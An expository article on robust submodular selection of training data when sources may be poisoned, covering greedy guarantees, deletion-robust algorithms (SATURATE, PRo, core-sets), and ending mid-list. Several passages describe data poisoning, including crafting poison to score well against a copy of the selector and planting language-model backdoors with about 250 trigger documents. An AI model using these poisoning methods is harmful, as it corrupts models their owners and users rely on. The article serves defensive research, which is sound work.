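# Robust submodular selection of training data when some sources may be poisoned

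## Choosing training data by diminishing returns, and what a poisoned source can do

Training-data selection means choosing a subset of a large collection of records on which to train a machine-learning model. A record may be an image with its label, a question with its answer or a patient's file. One well-studied family of methods scores whole subsets, counting what each new record adds to those already chosen, with diminishing returns as the subset grows. Such scores are called submodular, and for many of them a very simple algorithm is proven to give a result close to the best possible. The proof takes the records as given, but much training data now comes from parties whom the model's owner does not control, and some of them may want the model to misbehave. Research on robust selection studies which of the proven guarantees still hold in that case.

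The candidate pool V contains all n records from which the owner may choose. A source is a supplier, site or client that contributes many records to the pool. The budget k is the number of records the owner may choose.

### Why train on less than everything

The plainest reason to train on only part of the data is to save resources. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) points to the computing time, memory and energy that training on millions of images or texts consumes. Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes labelling as slow, tedious and prone to error, and suggests labelling only a subset whose labels would serve as well as labels on the whole. When the records sit at many separate sites, sending them to a central server also uses resources, as *RobustFSM* (Tran, Truong and Le,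 2025) points out. More data can also make a model worse. According to *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026), this is one reason owners who gather instruction records from public datasets, synthetic generators and vendors pass them through an automated selector before training.

Most pools also contain a lot of repetition. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two language models, or trained them further for a particular task, on subsets of three question-answering datasets. With most selection methods, accuracy levelled off at or before half of the data. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, used a much smaller set. Mistral-7B matched or exceeded its full-pool results with a training set of 1,350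 records, chosen from a pool of 270,000 and topped up with synthetic ones.

Random selection is a serious competitor to these methods. In experiments by Pandia and colleagues, it often did as well as, or better than, choosing the records that are hardest for a model. They attribute this to coverage. They grouped similar records into clusters and measured how far each subset's distribution over the clusters diverged from that of the full data. Accuracy tended to fall as divergence increased, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90, and random subsets diverged least. However, a random subset reproduces the pool's imbalances, and Bilmes objects that it can miss corner cases. On Tülu 3, a very mixed collection of instructions, taking one record from each cluster beat random sampling at small budgets.

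### Scoring a whole subset

A method that scores each record separately and keeps the top k cannot reward coverage. If one record scores well, so do its near-copies, and Zhao and colleagues observe that these fill the subset when the budget is tight. The remedy is to score whole subsets instead of individual records.

A set function f assigns a number to every subset of V. With n records there are 2ⁿ subsets, far too many to try. For an arbitrary f nothing short of trying them gives any assurance: Bilmes describes a function with the same value on every subset except a single better one, which a search can find only by luck. Two properties rule such cases out, and both concern the marginal gain, the rise in f when one record v joins a subset S:

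f(v | S) = f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S)

The function f is submodular if marginal gains never grow as the subset grows. For every pair of subsets S ⊆ T and every record v outside T,

f(v | S) ≥ f(v | T)

An equivalent condition, often easier to use in proofs, is f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B) for all subsets A and B. The function is monotone if adding records never lowers its value, meaning that S ⊆ T implies f(S) ≤ f(T). By convention, the empty subset has value 0.

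The objective that appears most often in this literature is facility location. It needs a similarity sim(a, u) ≥ 0 between any two records, and gives a subset S the value

f(S) = Σ max { sim(a, u) : a ∈ S }, summed over every record u in the pool V

Each record in the pool, chosen or not, contributes to f its similarity to the nearest chosen record. Adding a record can only raise these maxima, so f is monotone. It is also submodular, because a larger subset already covers any record u at least as well, so a new record raises the maximum for u by no more than it would have before the subset grew. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same formula for picking a representative training subset and for picking which records to label. Labeling usually follows a filter that keeps only the records the current model is uncertain about.

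For example, a pool might contain six records: three that are near-identical (a₁, a₂ and a₃), another near-identical pair (b₁ and b₂), and one unlike the rest (c). Similarity is 1 within a group, including between a record and itself, and 0 across groups. On its own, any a record has value 3, any b record has value 2, and c has value 1. Once a₁ is in the subset, a₂ and a₃ add nothing, while b₁ still adds 2 and c still adds 1. The pair {a₁, b₁} therefore has value 5, out of 6 for the whole pool.

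Scoring each record separately would have ranked the three a records first and selected two of them, for a value of 3. A random pair has an average value of 59/15, or about 3.9. No pair covers everything, and {a₁, b₁} leaves out the rare record, c. Facility location covers large clusters first, which suits a summary but is less suitable for someone who cares mainly about rare cases. With k = 3, the best subset has a value of 6, but only 6 of the 20 possible triples cover all three clusters.

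### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

The greedy algorithm starts from the empty subset and repeatedly adds the record with the largest marginal gain until it has k records. In the example, it takes an a record (gain 3) and then a b record (gain 2), which is the best pair. It does not always find the best subset, but for a monotone submodular f it reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) of the best value attainable with k records. This fraction is its approximation factor. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this result in 1978.

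Bilmes gives a version of the proof, as does *Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (Orlin, Schulz and Udwani, 2015). Let O be a best subset of k records, and let Sᵢ be the greedy subset after i steps.

1. f(O) ≤ f(O ∪ Sᵢ). This step uses monotonicity: adding the greedy records to O cannot lower its value.
2. f(O ∪ Sᵢ) ≤ f(Sᵢ) + Σ f(v | Sᵢ), summed over v in O. This step uses submodularity: if the records of O join Sᵢ one after another, none gains more than it would have gained by joining first.
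3. Each of those gains is at most f(Sᵢ₊₁) − f(Sᵢ), because the algorithm adds the record with the largest gain. O has k records, so the sum is at most k times that.

Combining these gives f(O) − f(Sᵢ) ≤ k [f(Sᵢ₊₁) − f(Sᵢ)], so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap in value between the greedy subset and the best one. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e.

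For small budgets, the factor is higher than its limit of 0.632. It is 0.75 for k = 2 and about 0.65 for k = 10. The factor guarantees greedy a fraction of the value of the best subset of size k, which is 5 in the example, rather than of the whole pool's value, which is 6. Orlin and colleagues also recall that no efficient algorithm can have a better factor in general unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of problems that seem intractable have fast solutions. So when a later result has a factor below 0.632 under attack, the difference is a fair measure of how much the attack weakens the guarantee.

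The proof needs both assumptions, but practical objectives do not always satisfy them. Zhao and colleagues maximise a score that adds up each record's relevance to a target task and subtracts a penalty for similarity among the chosen records. This score is submodular, but adding a redundant record can lower it, so step 1 fails. They still use the greedy algorithm because it is fast and has been stable in their tests, but they state that they claim no guarantee for it. Pooling data from several sources can break either assumption.

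### Four things an adversary can do

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. Some attackers can also set the labels. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls only the rest of each record. The poison rate p is the share of the pool that is poisoned.

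Research on selection studies four rather different threats under this heading, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

Chosen records may disappear after selection. Orlin and colleagues, and after them Bogunovic, Mitrović and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Submodular Maximization*, let an adversary remove up to τ records from the chosen subset, always the most damaging ones. The number τ is the deletion budget. Their own motivating cases are sensors that fail and users who strike pictures from a summary. For training data, the same mathematics describes an owner who has to delete records on learning that they are poisoned. The task is then to find the subset S of at most k records that maximises

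min { f(S \ Z) : Z ⊆ S, |Z| ≤ τ }

Both papers show that the ordinary greedy algorithm can do arbitrarily badly here, even when τ = 1.

Poisoned records can also do harm before selection starts, by distorting the scores. Facility location sums over the entire pool, so every poisoned record adds a term to the sum and changes the value assigned to honest records. Accidental errors can cause the same problem. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) say in *HyperCore* that existing selection methods often ignore possible annotation errors.

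A more careful attacker designs the poison to score well. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, the supplier generates many versions of each harmful record, scores them with a copy of the selector, and submits the highest-scoring version that is still harmful. In one setting with a poison rate of 1%, the poisoned share of the chosen subset was more than ten times its share of the pool. Their selectors rank records one at a time, so the figure does not carry over directly to submodular scores, but it does show that selecting for quality cannot be relied on to filter out poison. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) criticizes most earlier attack studies for assuming that the poison would reach training, when in practice it must first get past a selector.

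The last threat does not require poisoned records. In a federated system, the data stay with the participants, or clients, and a server combines what they report. Tran and colleagues study a setting where each client has a private objective and the server looks for the subset with the highest average value across these objectives. Byzantine clients can send the server anything and can coordinate with each other. In their tests, targeted attacks could degrade the standard federated algorithm by more than 90% even when fewer than half of the clients were Byzantine.

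The six-record pool, with k = 2, gives a small instance of each.

| Threat | What happens in the example | What remains of greedy's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen records are removed later | Greedy's pair is worth 5. If the a record goes, 2 is left. A pair of two a records is worth only 3 but keeps all 3 after any one removal. | It holds for the subset before the removal. |
| Poison distorts the scores | A source adds three identical records unlike anything else. Greedy now takes one of them and one a record, and its value on the six honest records drops from 5 to 3. | It holds for the value over all nine records, which is the wrong quantity. |
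| Poison is shaped to score well | A source adds one record with similarity 0.6 to all six. Alone it is worth 4.6, against 3.6 for an a record, so greedy takes it first. | It holds in full. The poisoned record really does have the highest value. |
| Participants report falsely | The site that holds c reports a gain of 4 for it. Greedy takes c and then an a record, for a true value of 4. | Step 3 of the proof fails, because the algorithm no longer compares true gains. |

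### From a high score to a good model

In three of the four rows, the theorem still holds for some quantity while the owner is worse off. This can happen because the theorem is about f. *SubZeroCore* (2025), which uses facility location to choose training images, correctly states that greedy selection attains about 63% of the maximum score of the chosen function. Whether a high score produces a good model is an empirical question. The correlations that Pandia and colleagues found suggest that coverage is a decent guide to model quality on ordinary data, but an adversary can easily make it unreliable.

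Suppose that a₁ has the same features as a₂ and a₃ but a false label, and that similarity depends only on features, as it does whenever selection happens before labelling. Then a₁ has value 3, the same as a₂ and a₃, and swapping a₁ for a₂ doesn't change the value of a subset. Greedy may well return {a₁, b₁}, which has the best attainable value, 5, but gives the model only a false label for half of the pool. Training on all six records would have included two true labels to counter the false one, but selection dropped those two records because they were redundant as measured by f.

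If the algorithm breaks ties at random, it picks a₁ one time in three. The average poisoned share of the subset is then 1/6, the same as in the pool. But if an attacker can make a₁ very slightly more similar to its neighbours, the algorithm picks it every time, and half of the subset is poisoned.

Including labels in the similarity only partly helps. If similarity is 0 whenever two labels differ, the false record has value 1, and greedy selection with k = 2 leaves it out. With k = 3 it ties with c for the last place, and with k = 4 both are selected. A mislabelled record and an honest rare one have the same value here, since each covers only itself. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, describe a similar flaw in selection by gradients (the directions in which single records push the model during training), where a record's credit for covering itself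 biases selection toward the noisiest records.

A small amount of poison can be enough to corrupt a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing a few documents in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. They tested whether the models would learn a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned it, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned records mattered far more than their share of the data.

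A change that small would not show up in any coverage score over a large pool. Still, if the number of poisoned records is what matters, choosing a small subset could itself be a defence. Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned records to the pool of 270,000 from which Zhao and colleagues select. A selection that keeps 0.5% of the pool, about 1,350 records, would include one or two of them on average if poisoned records were as likely to be chosen as any others. But if the attacker has made them score well, the selection could include all 250.

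Robustness can mean either surviving the removal of records or tolerating poison that stays in, and the two are easy to confuse. The pair {a₁, a₂} gives the best protection against losing one record. If an audit finds the false label on a₁ and deletes the record, a₂ still covers the cluster and the value remains 3. Without an audit, the value is also 3, but the owner trains on two contradictory labels for the same features. The deletion budget τ limits how many records are removed, but poisoned records have to be found first. Souly and colleagues note that this is hard with backdoors, which ordinary evaluation can miss altogether because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

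## Choosing a fixed subset that survives the removal of any few records

A data owner may have to delete up to τ of the chosen records without being able to replace them. The owner therefore wants the subset S of at most k records that keeps the most value after the worst such removal. The value left after that removal is the robust value of S, written g(S). *Resilient Monotone Submodular Maximization* (Tzoumas, Gatsis and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a game with two moves, in which the owner picks S and then an adversary who has seen S picks the set Z of up to τ records to remove.

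Planning for the worst removal makes sense even when the deletions come from an audit, which removes whatever poison it happens to find. A supplier who shapes poison to score well gets it among the greedy algorithm's first picks, so a successful audit deletes the records that provide most of the subset's value. Planning for the worst also means the owner does not have to estimate how likely each removal is.

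### Why the greedy algorithm fails

Bogunovic and colleagues show the failure with a pool of three records. The values below use n = 10 and ε = 1 for the example's two free parameters.

| Subset | Value | Value after the worst single removal |
|---|---|---|
| {s₁} | 10 | 0 |
| {s₂} | 1 | 0 |
| {s₃} | 9 | 0 |
| {s₁, s₂} | 11 | 1 |
| {s₁, s₃} | 10 | 9 |
| {s₂, s₃} | 10 | 1 |

If s₁ covers ten items, s₃ covers nine of those ten, and s₂ covers only one other item, greedy with k = 2 takes s₁ and then s₂, because s₂ adds 1 and s₃ adds nothing. This pair covers 11 items, but only 1 if s₁ is removed. The pair {s₁, s₃} covers 10 items and still covers at least 9 if either record is removed. If s₁ covered a thousand items and s₃ covered 999 of them, removing s₁ would still leave greedy's pair with only 1, while the other pair would keep 999. Greedy therefore guarantees no fixed fraction of the best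 robust value.

Running greedy on the robust value itself can also fail. Any single record has robust value 0, so greedy has no basis for choosing the first one. If it starts with s₂, it ends with a robust value of 1 whatever it adds. The function g is also not submodular, because s₃ adds 0 to the empty subset but 9 to {s₁}. Orlin and colleagues report that this version, too, can do arbitrarily badly when it adds one record at a time. Taking the k records with the highest individual values guarantees an approximation factor of only about 1/(k − τ), or roughly 1% for k = 100 and τ = 7.

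### How hard the problem is

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can beat greedy's usual factor of 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) for this problem. Orlin and colleagues prove this by reducing the ordinary selection problem to the removal problem. Given any pool and budget k, they add τ decoy records, each worth more than any k of the original records together and overlapping with no other record, and raise the budget to k + τ. The best subset then consists of the decoys and the best k original records, because the adversary will always remove the decoys. An efficient algorithm with a better factor for the removal problem would therefore also beat the known limit for the ordinary problem.

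Finding the worst removal Z is NP-hard even when the subset S is fixed. The limit on the size of Z makes the problem hard. Without that limit, efficient algorithms could minimise f(S \ Z), because it is a submodular function of Z, but the adversary would then just remove everything.

Finding the worst removal is hard because it would settle whether a network contains a fully connected group of a given size, which is a classic NP-hard problem. Let each chosen record be a link between two people in a social network, and let f count the people with at least one link. Suppose the adversary may remove all but six links and wants the remaining six to involve as few people as possible. Those six can involve only four people if and only if the network contains four people who are all linked to one another. The same argument applies to larger groups.

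An owner therefore cannot, in general, compute how robust a chosen subset is. For k = 100 and τ = 7 there are about 16 billion possible removals. Bogunovic and colleagues used an exact search for small and moderate cases and a greedy adversary for larger ones. The greedy adversary repeatedly removes whichever record's loss does the most damage. It can miss the worst removal, so it may overestimate the subset's robustness, although in their tests it did about as much harm as the exact search.

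### SATURATE: full value from a larger subset

The removal problem goes back to *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008), which treats the more general problem of choosing a subset whose lowest score across several monotone submodular objectives f₁, …, f_N is as high as possible. To put removal in this form, let f_B(S) = f(S \ B) be the value of S after B is removed, for each set B of τ records. *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, by the same four researchers, notes that each f_B is also monotone and submodular. A subset therefore keeps a high value after the worst removal if it scores well on every f_B.

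Their algorithm, SATURATE, works as follows.

1. Guess a target c for the lowest score.
2. Cap every objective at c, so that a surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on another, and take the average. This average is monotone and submodular, and it equals c exactly when every objective has reached c.
3. Add records greedily by their gain in the capped average until it reaches c.
4. If this took more than αk records, where α ≥ 1 is an allowance for overshooting the budget, lower the target. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range each time.

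The average can guide the selection when the minimum cannot. In the three-record pool with τ = 1, there are three objectives, one for each record that might be removed. At a target of 9, s₁ alone scores 0 if s₁ is removed and 9 after capping in the other two cases, for an average of 6. Adding s₂ would raise the average to about 6.3, but adding s₃ raises it to 9 and reaches the target. The record s₃ ties with s₁ for the first pick, and starting with it leads to the same pair. Reaching a target of 10 takes all three records, so with α = 1, SATURATE settles on {s₁, s₃}, the best pair.

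In general, SATURATE's lowest score is at least as high as that of the best subset of size k, provided that α is large enough. The required α grows logarithmically. *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, an earlier conference paper by the same team, proves that exceeding k is unavoidable for the general problem, because no efficient algorithm limited to k records can guarantee any positive fraction of the best lowest score unless P = NP.

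Protecting against removal can require a much larger subset and far more computation. According to Tzoumas and colleagues, the subset can contain up to k[1 + 2 log(τk log n)] records, and the algorithm evaluates f on the order of n²(k/τ)^τ times. With n = 10,000, k = 100, τ = 10 and natural logarithms, the subset can contain about 1,900 records instead of 100, and the algorithm needs on the order of 10¹⁸ evaluations, compared with about a million for greedy.

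The size bound is pessimistic in practice. Krause and colleagues ran SATURATE with α = 1 to choose rainfall measurement sites among 167 locations, and it did far better than greedy at limiting the worst uncertainty at any location. But that problem had one objective per location, while removal has one for every possible set of lost records. *Multi-Objective Maximization of Monotone Submodular Functions with Cardinality Constraint* (2017) points out that in some applications, such as the design of experiments, the number of objectives can be chosen to trade optimality against robustness. With removal, the number is fixed once the owner has chosen τ.

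### Protecting the first few picks

The impossibility result covers arbitrary collections of objectives, but the functions f_B all come from a single f. Orlin and colleagues use this to get the first constant-factor approximation for a subset of at most k records.

The problem is easier when at most one record can be removed (τ = 1) and every record has a spare copy that is worth the same and adds nothing once the original is in the subset. An owner could run greedy for k/2 steps and then add a copy of every record it picked. Removing any one record would then not lower the subset's value, but half of the subset would be copies, and the approximation factor is only about 0.393. Copying just the first two records that greedy picks is enough to reach 0.632 for large k.

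To see why, let z be the record whose removal does the most damage, and let λ be the share of the subset's value lost with it. Suppose z is uncopied. Greedy always takes the record with the largest gain, and a record's gain can only shrink as the subset grows. So each copied pick, and the first uncopied pick, added at least as much value when greedy took it as z contributes at the end. If j is the number of copied picks plus one, the first j picks therefore account for at least a share jλ of the subset's value.

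The second ingredient is that greedy beats its own guarantee when its first few picks hold much of the value. If they hold a share s, greedy reaches (e − 1)/(e − s) of the best value for large k, rather than (e − 1)/e. With half of the value in the first two picks, for example, the factor is about 0.77. After the removal, the owner keeps at least this fraction of the best robust value:

(1 − λ)(e − 1) / (e − jλ), where λ is at most 1/j

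With no copies, j = 1, and the fraction falls to 0 as λ approaches 1, which is the failure in the three-record pool. With one copied pick, j = 2, and the lowest possible fraction is 0.5, at λ = 1/2. With two copied picks, j = 3, and the fraction never falls below 0.632. When j is below e, about 2.718, a more damaging removal leaves a smaller fraction of the best value. When j is above e, a removal can be very damaging only if greedy had done so well beforehand that the owner still keeps a larger fraction. Copying more than two picks takes up space without improving the factor, which is already at its maximum.

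For larger τ, the same reasoning leads to copying the first 2τ picks τ times each. That makes 2τ² records that add no value, so the factor approaches 0.632 only if τ is well below √k. But the later picks matter less, and Orlin and colleagues show that it is enough to make τ copies of each of the first two picks, half as many of each of the next four, a quarter as many of each of the next eight, and so on. The total number of copies is then on the order of τ log τ, and τ only has to be small compared with k.

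Real pools contain many near-copies, but an owner cannot count on finding one for every valuable record. The general algorithm therefore selects new records as if ones it has already chosen were missing. For τ = 1, it takes the record with the highest value and then continues greedily without counting that record. It picks a copy if one exists, and otherwise looks for records that together cover the same information. In the three-record pool, it takes s₁ and then, ignoring s₁, chooses s₃ (worth 9) over s₂ (worth 1), which gives the best pair.

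For general τ, the algorithm runs greedy τ times, each time ignoring the records already chosen. Each run adds a group of about τ log k records, and these τ groups form the robust part. A final greedy run, which also ignores the records already chosen, fills the rest of the budget and forms the main part.

Removing a record from every group uses all τ of the adversary's removals, so if it takes anything from the main part, at least one group stays whole. Each record in that group added at least as much value when it was chosen as any record in the main part could add to the group. The group has at least log k times as many records as the adversary can take from the main part, so the loss is a small fraction of the group's value, and that fraction shrinks towards zero as k grows.

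The factor is nevertheless 0.387 rather than 0.632, because in the proof the value may be split between the two parts. Let x be the highest value the owner could still get from records outside the robust part, as a share of the best robust value. Whatever the adversary removes, the rest of the robust part is worth at least 1 − x. The main part, chosen greedily, is worth about 0.632x. The worst case is x ≈ 0.613, where both values are about 0.387. For τ = 1, Orlin and colleagues construct a pool on which the simple version of the algorithm does no better than this.

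They also give algorithms with higher factors for very small τ. For τ = 1, a fast algorithm reaches about 0.555. It ignores the first pick only until that pick's contribution has become small enough, then does the same with the second. For any fixed τ, a randomised algorithm comes within ε of 0.632, but the number of evaluations grows as n^(1/ε³). Coming within 0.1 would mean an exponent of 1,000, so this result only shows what is possible in principle.

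### PRo: buckets of doubling size

The τ equal groups take up about τ² log k records, which again limits τ to well below √k. Bogunovic and colleagues remove that limit with the PRo ("partitioned robust") algorithm. It protects early picks more heavily than later ones, extending that idea to the general case.

PRo divides the robust part into partitions numbered from i = 0 to ⌈log₂ τ⌉. Partition i has ⌈τ/2ⁱ⌉ buckets of 2ⁱη records each, where η is a whole number that the owner sets. Greedy fills the buckets one at a time, starting afresh for each and ignoring every record in earlier buckets. It then fills the rest of the budget in the same way. The procedure needs on the order of nk evaluations of f, like greedy itself.

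For τ = 8 and η = 1, there are four partitions of eight records.

| Partition | Buckets | Records in each bucket | Records in the partition | Most that the least damaged bucket can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

PRo's robust part has 32 records. Ignoring its logarithmic factor, the earlier algorithm would use eight groups of eight, or 64 records. With k = 100, PRo therefore has 68 records left for the main part instead of 36.

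The last column follows from a pigeonhole argument. If every bucket in partition i lost more than 2ⁱ records, the adversary would have removed more than τ records in total. So each partition has at least one bucket that loses at most 2ⁱ of its 2ⁱη records, a share of at most 1/η.

The rest of the proof shows that these lightly damaged buckets, taken together, are worth almost as much as the last of them was before the removal. While greedy fills a bucket, it passes over all the records that end up in later ones, so none of those can add more to the finished bucket than its own records added on average. The next bucket in the chain is twice as large and loses at most 2ⁱ records, so the lost records could have added at most 2/η of the previous bucket's value. These losses build up over roughly log τ partitions, so Bogunovic and colleagues let η grow as log²k to make the total vanish as k grows.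 The final factor is 0.387, for the same reason as before, but it now holds whenever τ is smaller than k by more than a few logarithmic factors.

### What the theorem covers at realistic sizes

The factor of 0.387 is a limit for very large k. For a given k, the theorem has two conditions:

η ≥ 4(log k + 1) and 2 ≤ τ ≤ k / (3η(log k + 2))

For k = 10,000, log k is about 13.3. The first condition then requires η to be at least 58, and the second limits τ to 10,000 / (3 × 58 × 15.3), or about 3.8. The theorem therefore covers the removal of at most three of the 10,000 records, and its formula gives a factor of about 0.34 in that case. Natural logarithms would raise the limit only to seven, and they would not fit an algorithm that doubles its buckets. With η at log²k, the setting behind the 0.387 limit, k = 10,000 would allow only one removal.

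The theorem gives no guarantee for smaller budgets. It covers τ = 2 only once k reaches about 4,500, which is more than three times the 1,350 records on which Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. For τ = 250, the owner would have to choose about 1.5 million records.

The limit on τ is this strict partly because the proof uses a loose upper bound on the size of the robust part. The limit is only needed to ensure that this part fits into the budget. For τ = 8 and η = 58, the exact size is 32 × 58 = 1,856 records, well within the budget of 10,000, and the theorem's formula gives a factor of about 0.31. Using the exact size therefore extends the guarantee to more removals, but only with buckets dozens of times larger than those in the table.

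Bogunovic and colleagues set η = 1 in their experiments and report that this works well, but the guarantee does not apply to that setting. With η = 1, even the least damaged bucket of 2ⁱ records can lose all of them, so the pigeonhole step provides no protection. Some robustness remains, because removing one whole partition takes all τ removals and leaves the others intact, but the evidence for how well this works is experimental.

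### How PRo did in tests

Bogunovic and colleagues compared PRo with greedy and with the algorithm of Orlin and colleagues on two social networks, a set of small images and a set of molecules. On the networks, f counts the accounts that are in the chosen subset or directly connected to an account in it. On the images and molecules, f measures how closely the chosen examples represent the whole collection, much as facility location does. An exact search found the worst removal in each case.

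| Data | Settings | Best after the worst removal |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook network, 4,039 accounts | τ = 7 with k varying; k = 50 with τ varying | PRo |
| Twitter network, 81,306 accounts | τ = 7 with k varying; k = 100 with τ varying | PRo |
| Tiny Images, 10,000 images | τ = 7 with k varying; k = 100 with τ varying | Greedy, slightly ahead of PRo |
| Molecules, 7,211 compounds | τ = 6 with k varying; k = 50 with τ varying | PRo |

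Before any removal, greedy had the highest value on every dataset, as expected, because it uses none of its budget for protection. Removal then reduced its value sharply on the Facebook network, because a few early picks held most of the value. On Tiny Images, the value was spread more evenly over the chosen records. Greedy still lost a good deal there, but it stayed slightly ahead of PRo, which had used part of its budget to guard against value being concentrated in a few records.

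Greedy records the gain of each pick, so an owner can check for this concentration before adding protection. For τ = 1, the analysis by Orlin and colleagues gives a precise test. If the most damaging removal from greedy's subset is not one of its first two picks, plain greedy already has the best possible approximation factor for large k.

A further test used the greedy adversary with k = 100 and larger values of τ. In this test, a faster version of greedy that evaluates only a random sample of records at each step lowered PRo's value slightly. All of these results concern f, and none of the experiments trained a model on the surviving records.

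### Losing a large share of the subset

If an audit rejects a fifth of the chosen records, τ is a fixed share of k, and PRo's guarantee does not apply however large k is. Tzoumas and colleagues give an algorithm for any τ up to k. It first selects the τ records with the highest individual values, called the bait, and then fills the rest of the budget greedily as if the bait had not been chosen. If the adversary removes all the bait, the greedy selection remains intact. For each bait record the adversary leaves, a record with high individual value remains to offset the greedy record removed instead.

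The factor depends on the curvature κ of f. This is the largest share of its stand-alone value that any record can lose when all the others are already present. If records never overlap, κ = 0, and if some record becomes worthless, κ = 1. The algorithm reaches at least

max(1 − κ, 1/(τ + 1)) × (1 − e^(−κ))/κ

of the best robust value. With κ below about 0.5, this is higher than 0.387. Training pools are unlikely to be so favourable: under facility location, a single pair of exact duplicates makes κ = 1. The factor is then 0.632/(τ + 1), or about 0.08 for τ = 7. That is low, but it holds at k = 100, where PRo's theorem does not apply. *Resilient Non-Submodular Maximization over Matroid Constraints* (2018) extends the approach to more complicated limits on which records may go together.

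The final version of Orlin and colleagues' paper leaves open whether an algorithm can reach 0.632 instead of 0.387 when τ grows more slowly than k, and whether any constant factor is possible when τ is a fixed share of k. Bogunovic, Zhao and Cevher (2018), in *Robust Maximization of Non-Submodular Objectives*, prove constant factors for the second case, but these depend on further properties of f. *Robust Sequence Submodular Maximization* (2020), which extends the problem to selections where order matters, lists the same progression of results and no higher factor. Both questions still appear to be open for monotone submodular functions in general.

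Much of the later work no longer requires a fixed subset. *Deletion Robust Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization over Matroids* (2022) calls the fixed subset the most prohibitive version of deletion robustness in the literature, and studies the case where the owner stores extra records and chooses again after the removal. In *A General Framework for Dynamic Consistent Submodular Maximization* (2026), the solution changes continually as records arrive and disappear.

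## Keeping a reserve so the subset can be rebuilt after removals

An owner who can choose again after a deletion does not need a subset that survives intact. It is enough to have good replacements in store. Selection then has two stages. The owner first reads the pool and stores a core-set R, which is somewhat larger than k. Someone then deletes a set D of up to d records from the pool, and the owner chooses at most k records from what is left of R. The core-set has approximation factor α if the rebuilt subset B satisfies, on average over the algorithm's random choices,

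E[f(B)] ≥ α · max { f(S) : S ⊆ V \ D, |S| ≤ k }

The right-hand side is the best anyone could have done knowing the deletions in advance. In the fixed-subset problem, τ removals leave only k − τ records, and Dütting, Fusco and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deletion Robust Submodular Maximization over Matroids* that k removals leave nothing of any fixed subset. But a rebuilt subset can have k records again, and d can be larger than k.

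An audit may find poison in the chosen records, a supplier may withdraw its data, or a person may ask for their records to be deleted. Rebuilding the subset from the reserved core-set saves the work of selecting again. This is practical when the deletion comes before training, or when the owner is going to retrain anyway, because a model that has already learned from a deleted record still has to be retrained or repaired. If the chosen records needed labels, their replacements will too.

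An owner who keeps the whole pool can rerun greedy selection on the remaining data. Core-sets are for pools that arrive as a stream too large to store, or that are too large to search again after every deletion. They still require computing f, which for facility location takes the entire pool. The theorems also keep f fixed after a deletion, so facility location still counts coverage of the deleted poison.

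### How large the reserve has to be

Dütting and colleagues give an example in which a small core-set must fail. In it, k + d records are worth 1 each, their values add up, and all other records are worthless. The adversary deletes d of the valuable records, and the owner cannot predict which. If the core-set holds w valuable records, on average only w · k/(k + d) of them survive, while the best surviving subset is worth k. Guaranteeing half of the best value therefore requires storing at least half of the k + d records, which is 800 records when k = 1,350 and d = 250. In general, guaranteeing any constant fraction of the best value requires a core-set that grows in proportion to k + d.

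*Deletion-Robust Submodular Maximization* (Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and Krause, 2017) gave an early method that stores far more than this. It runs d + 1 copies of an ordinary one-pass selection algorithm. Every arriving record goes to the first copy, and each copy passes the records it rejects to the next. No two copies hold the same record, so d deletions leave at least one copy's solution untouched, even if the adversary can see everything in the store. Deletions may come at any point in the stream.

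The drawback is that the store grows with d times k. For a budget of 1,350 and 250 deletions, 251 copies of 1,350 records each would hold 338,850 records, which is more than the whole pool of 270,000 instructions in the earlier example.

### Drawing from pools of near-equal records

Kazemi, Zadimoghaddam and Karbasi (2017), in *Deletion-Robust Submodular Maximization at Scale*, replace most of this duplication with random selection. They start from a pool of identical records in which every non-empty subset has value 1. Once greedy has chosen one record, the others have a marginal gain of 0, so it need not keep any of them. An adversary who can predict the choice can then leave the owner with nothing by deleting that one record. But if the algorithm draws its record at random from a pool of at least d/ε, an adversary who makes up to d deletions without seeing the draw deletes that record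 with probability at most ε. For d = 250 and ε = 0.1, a pool of 2,500 records limits the risk to one in ten.

Real records are not identical, so the algorithm groups them by marginal gain.

1. Set aside the d + 1 records with the highest individual values. At least one of them will survive.
2. Take the lowest of these values as the top gain level. Add further levels below it, each lower by a factor of 1 + ε, down to about 1/(2k) of the top one.
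3. Starting at the top level, gather the records whose marginal gain over the records drawn so far lies between this level and the next one up. As long as there are at least d/ε of them, draw one at random and recompute the gains. Stop drawing once there are k drawn records.
4. When fewer than d/ε records are left at a level, store them all as backups and move down.

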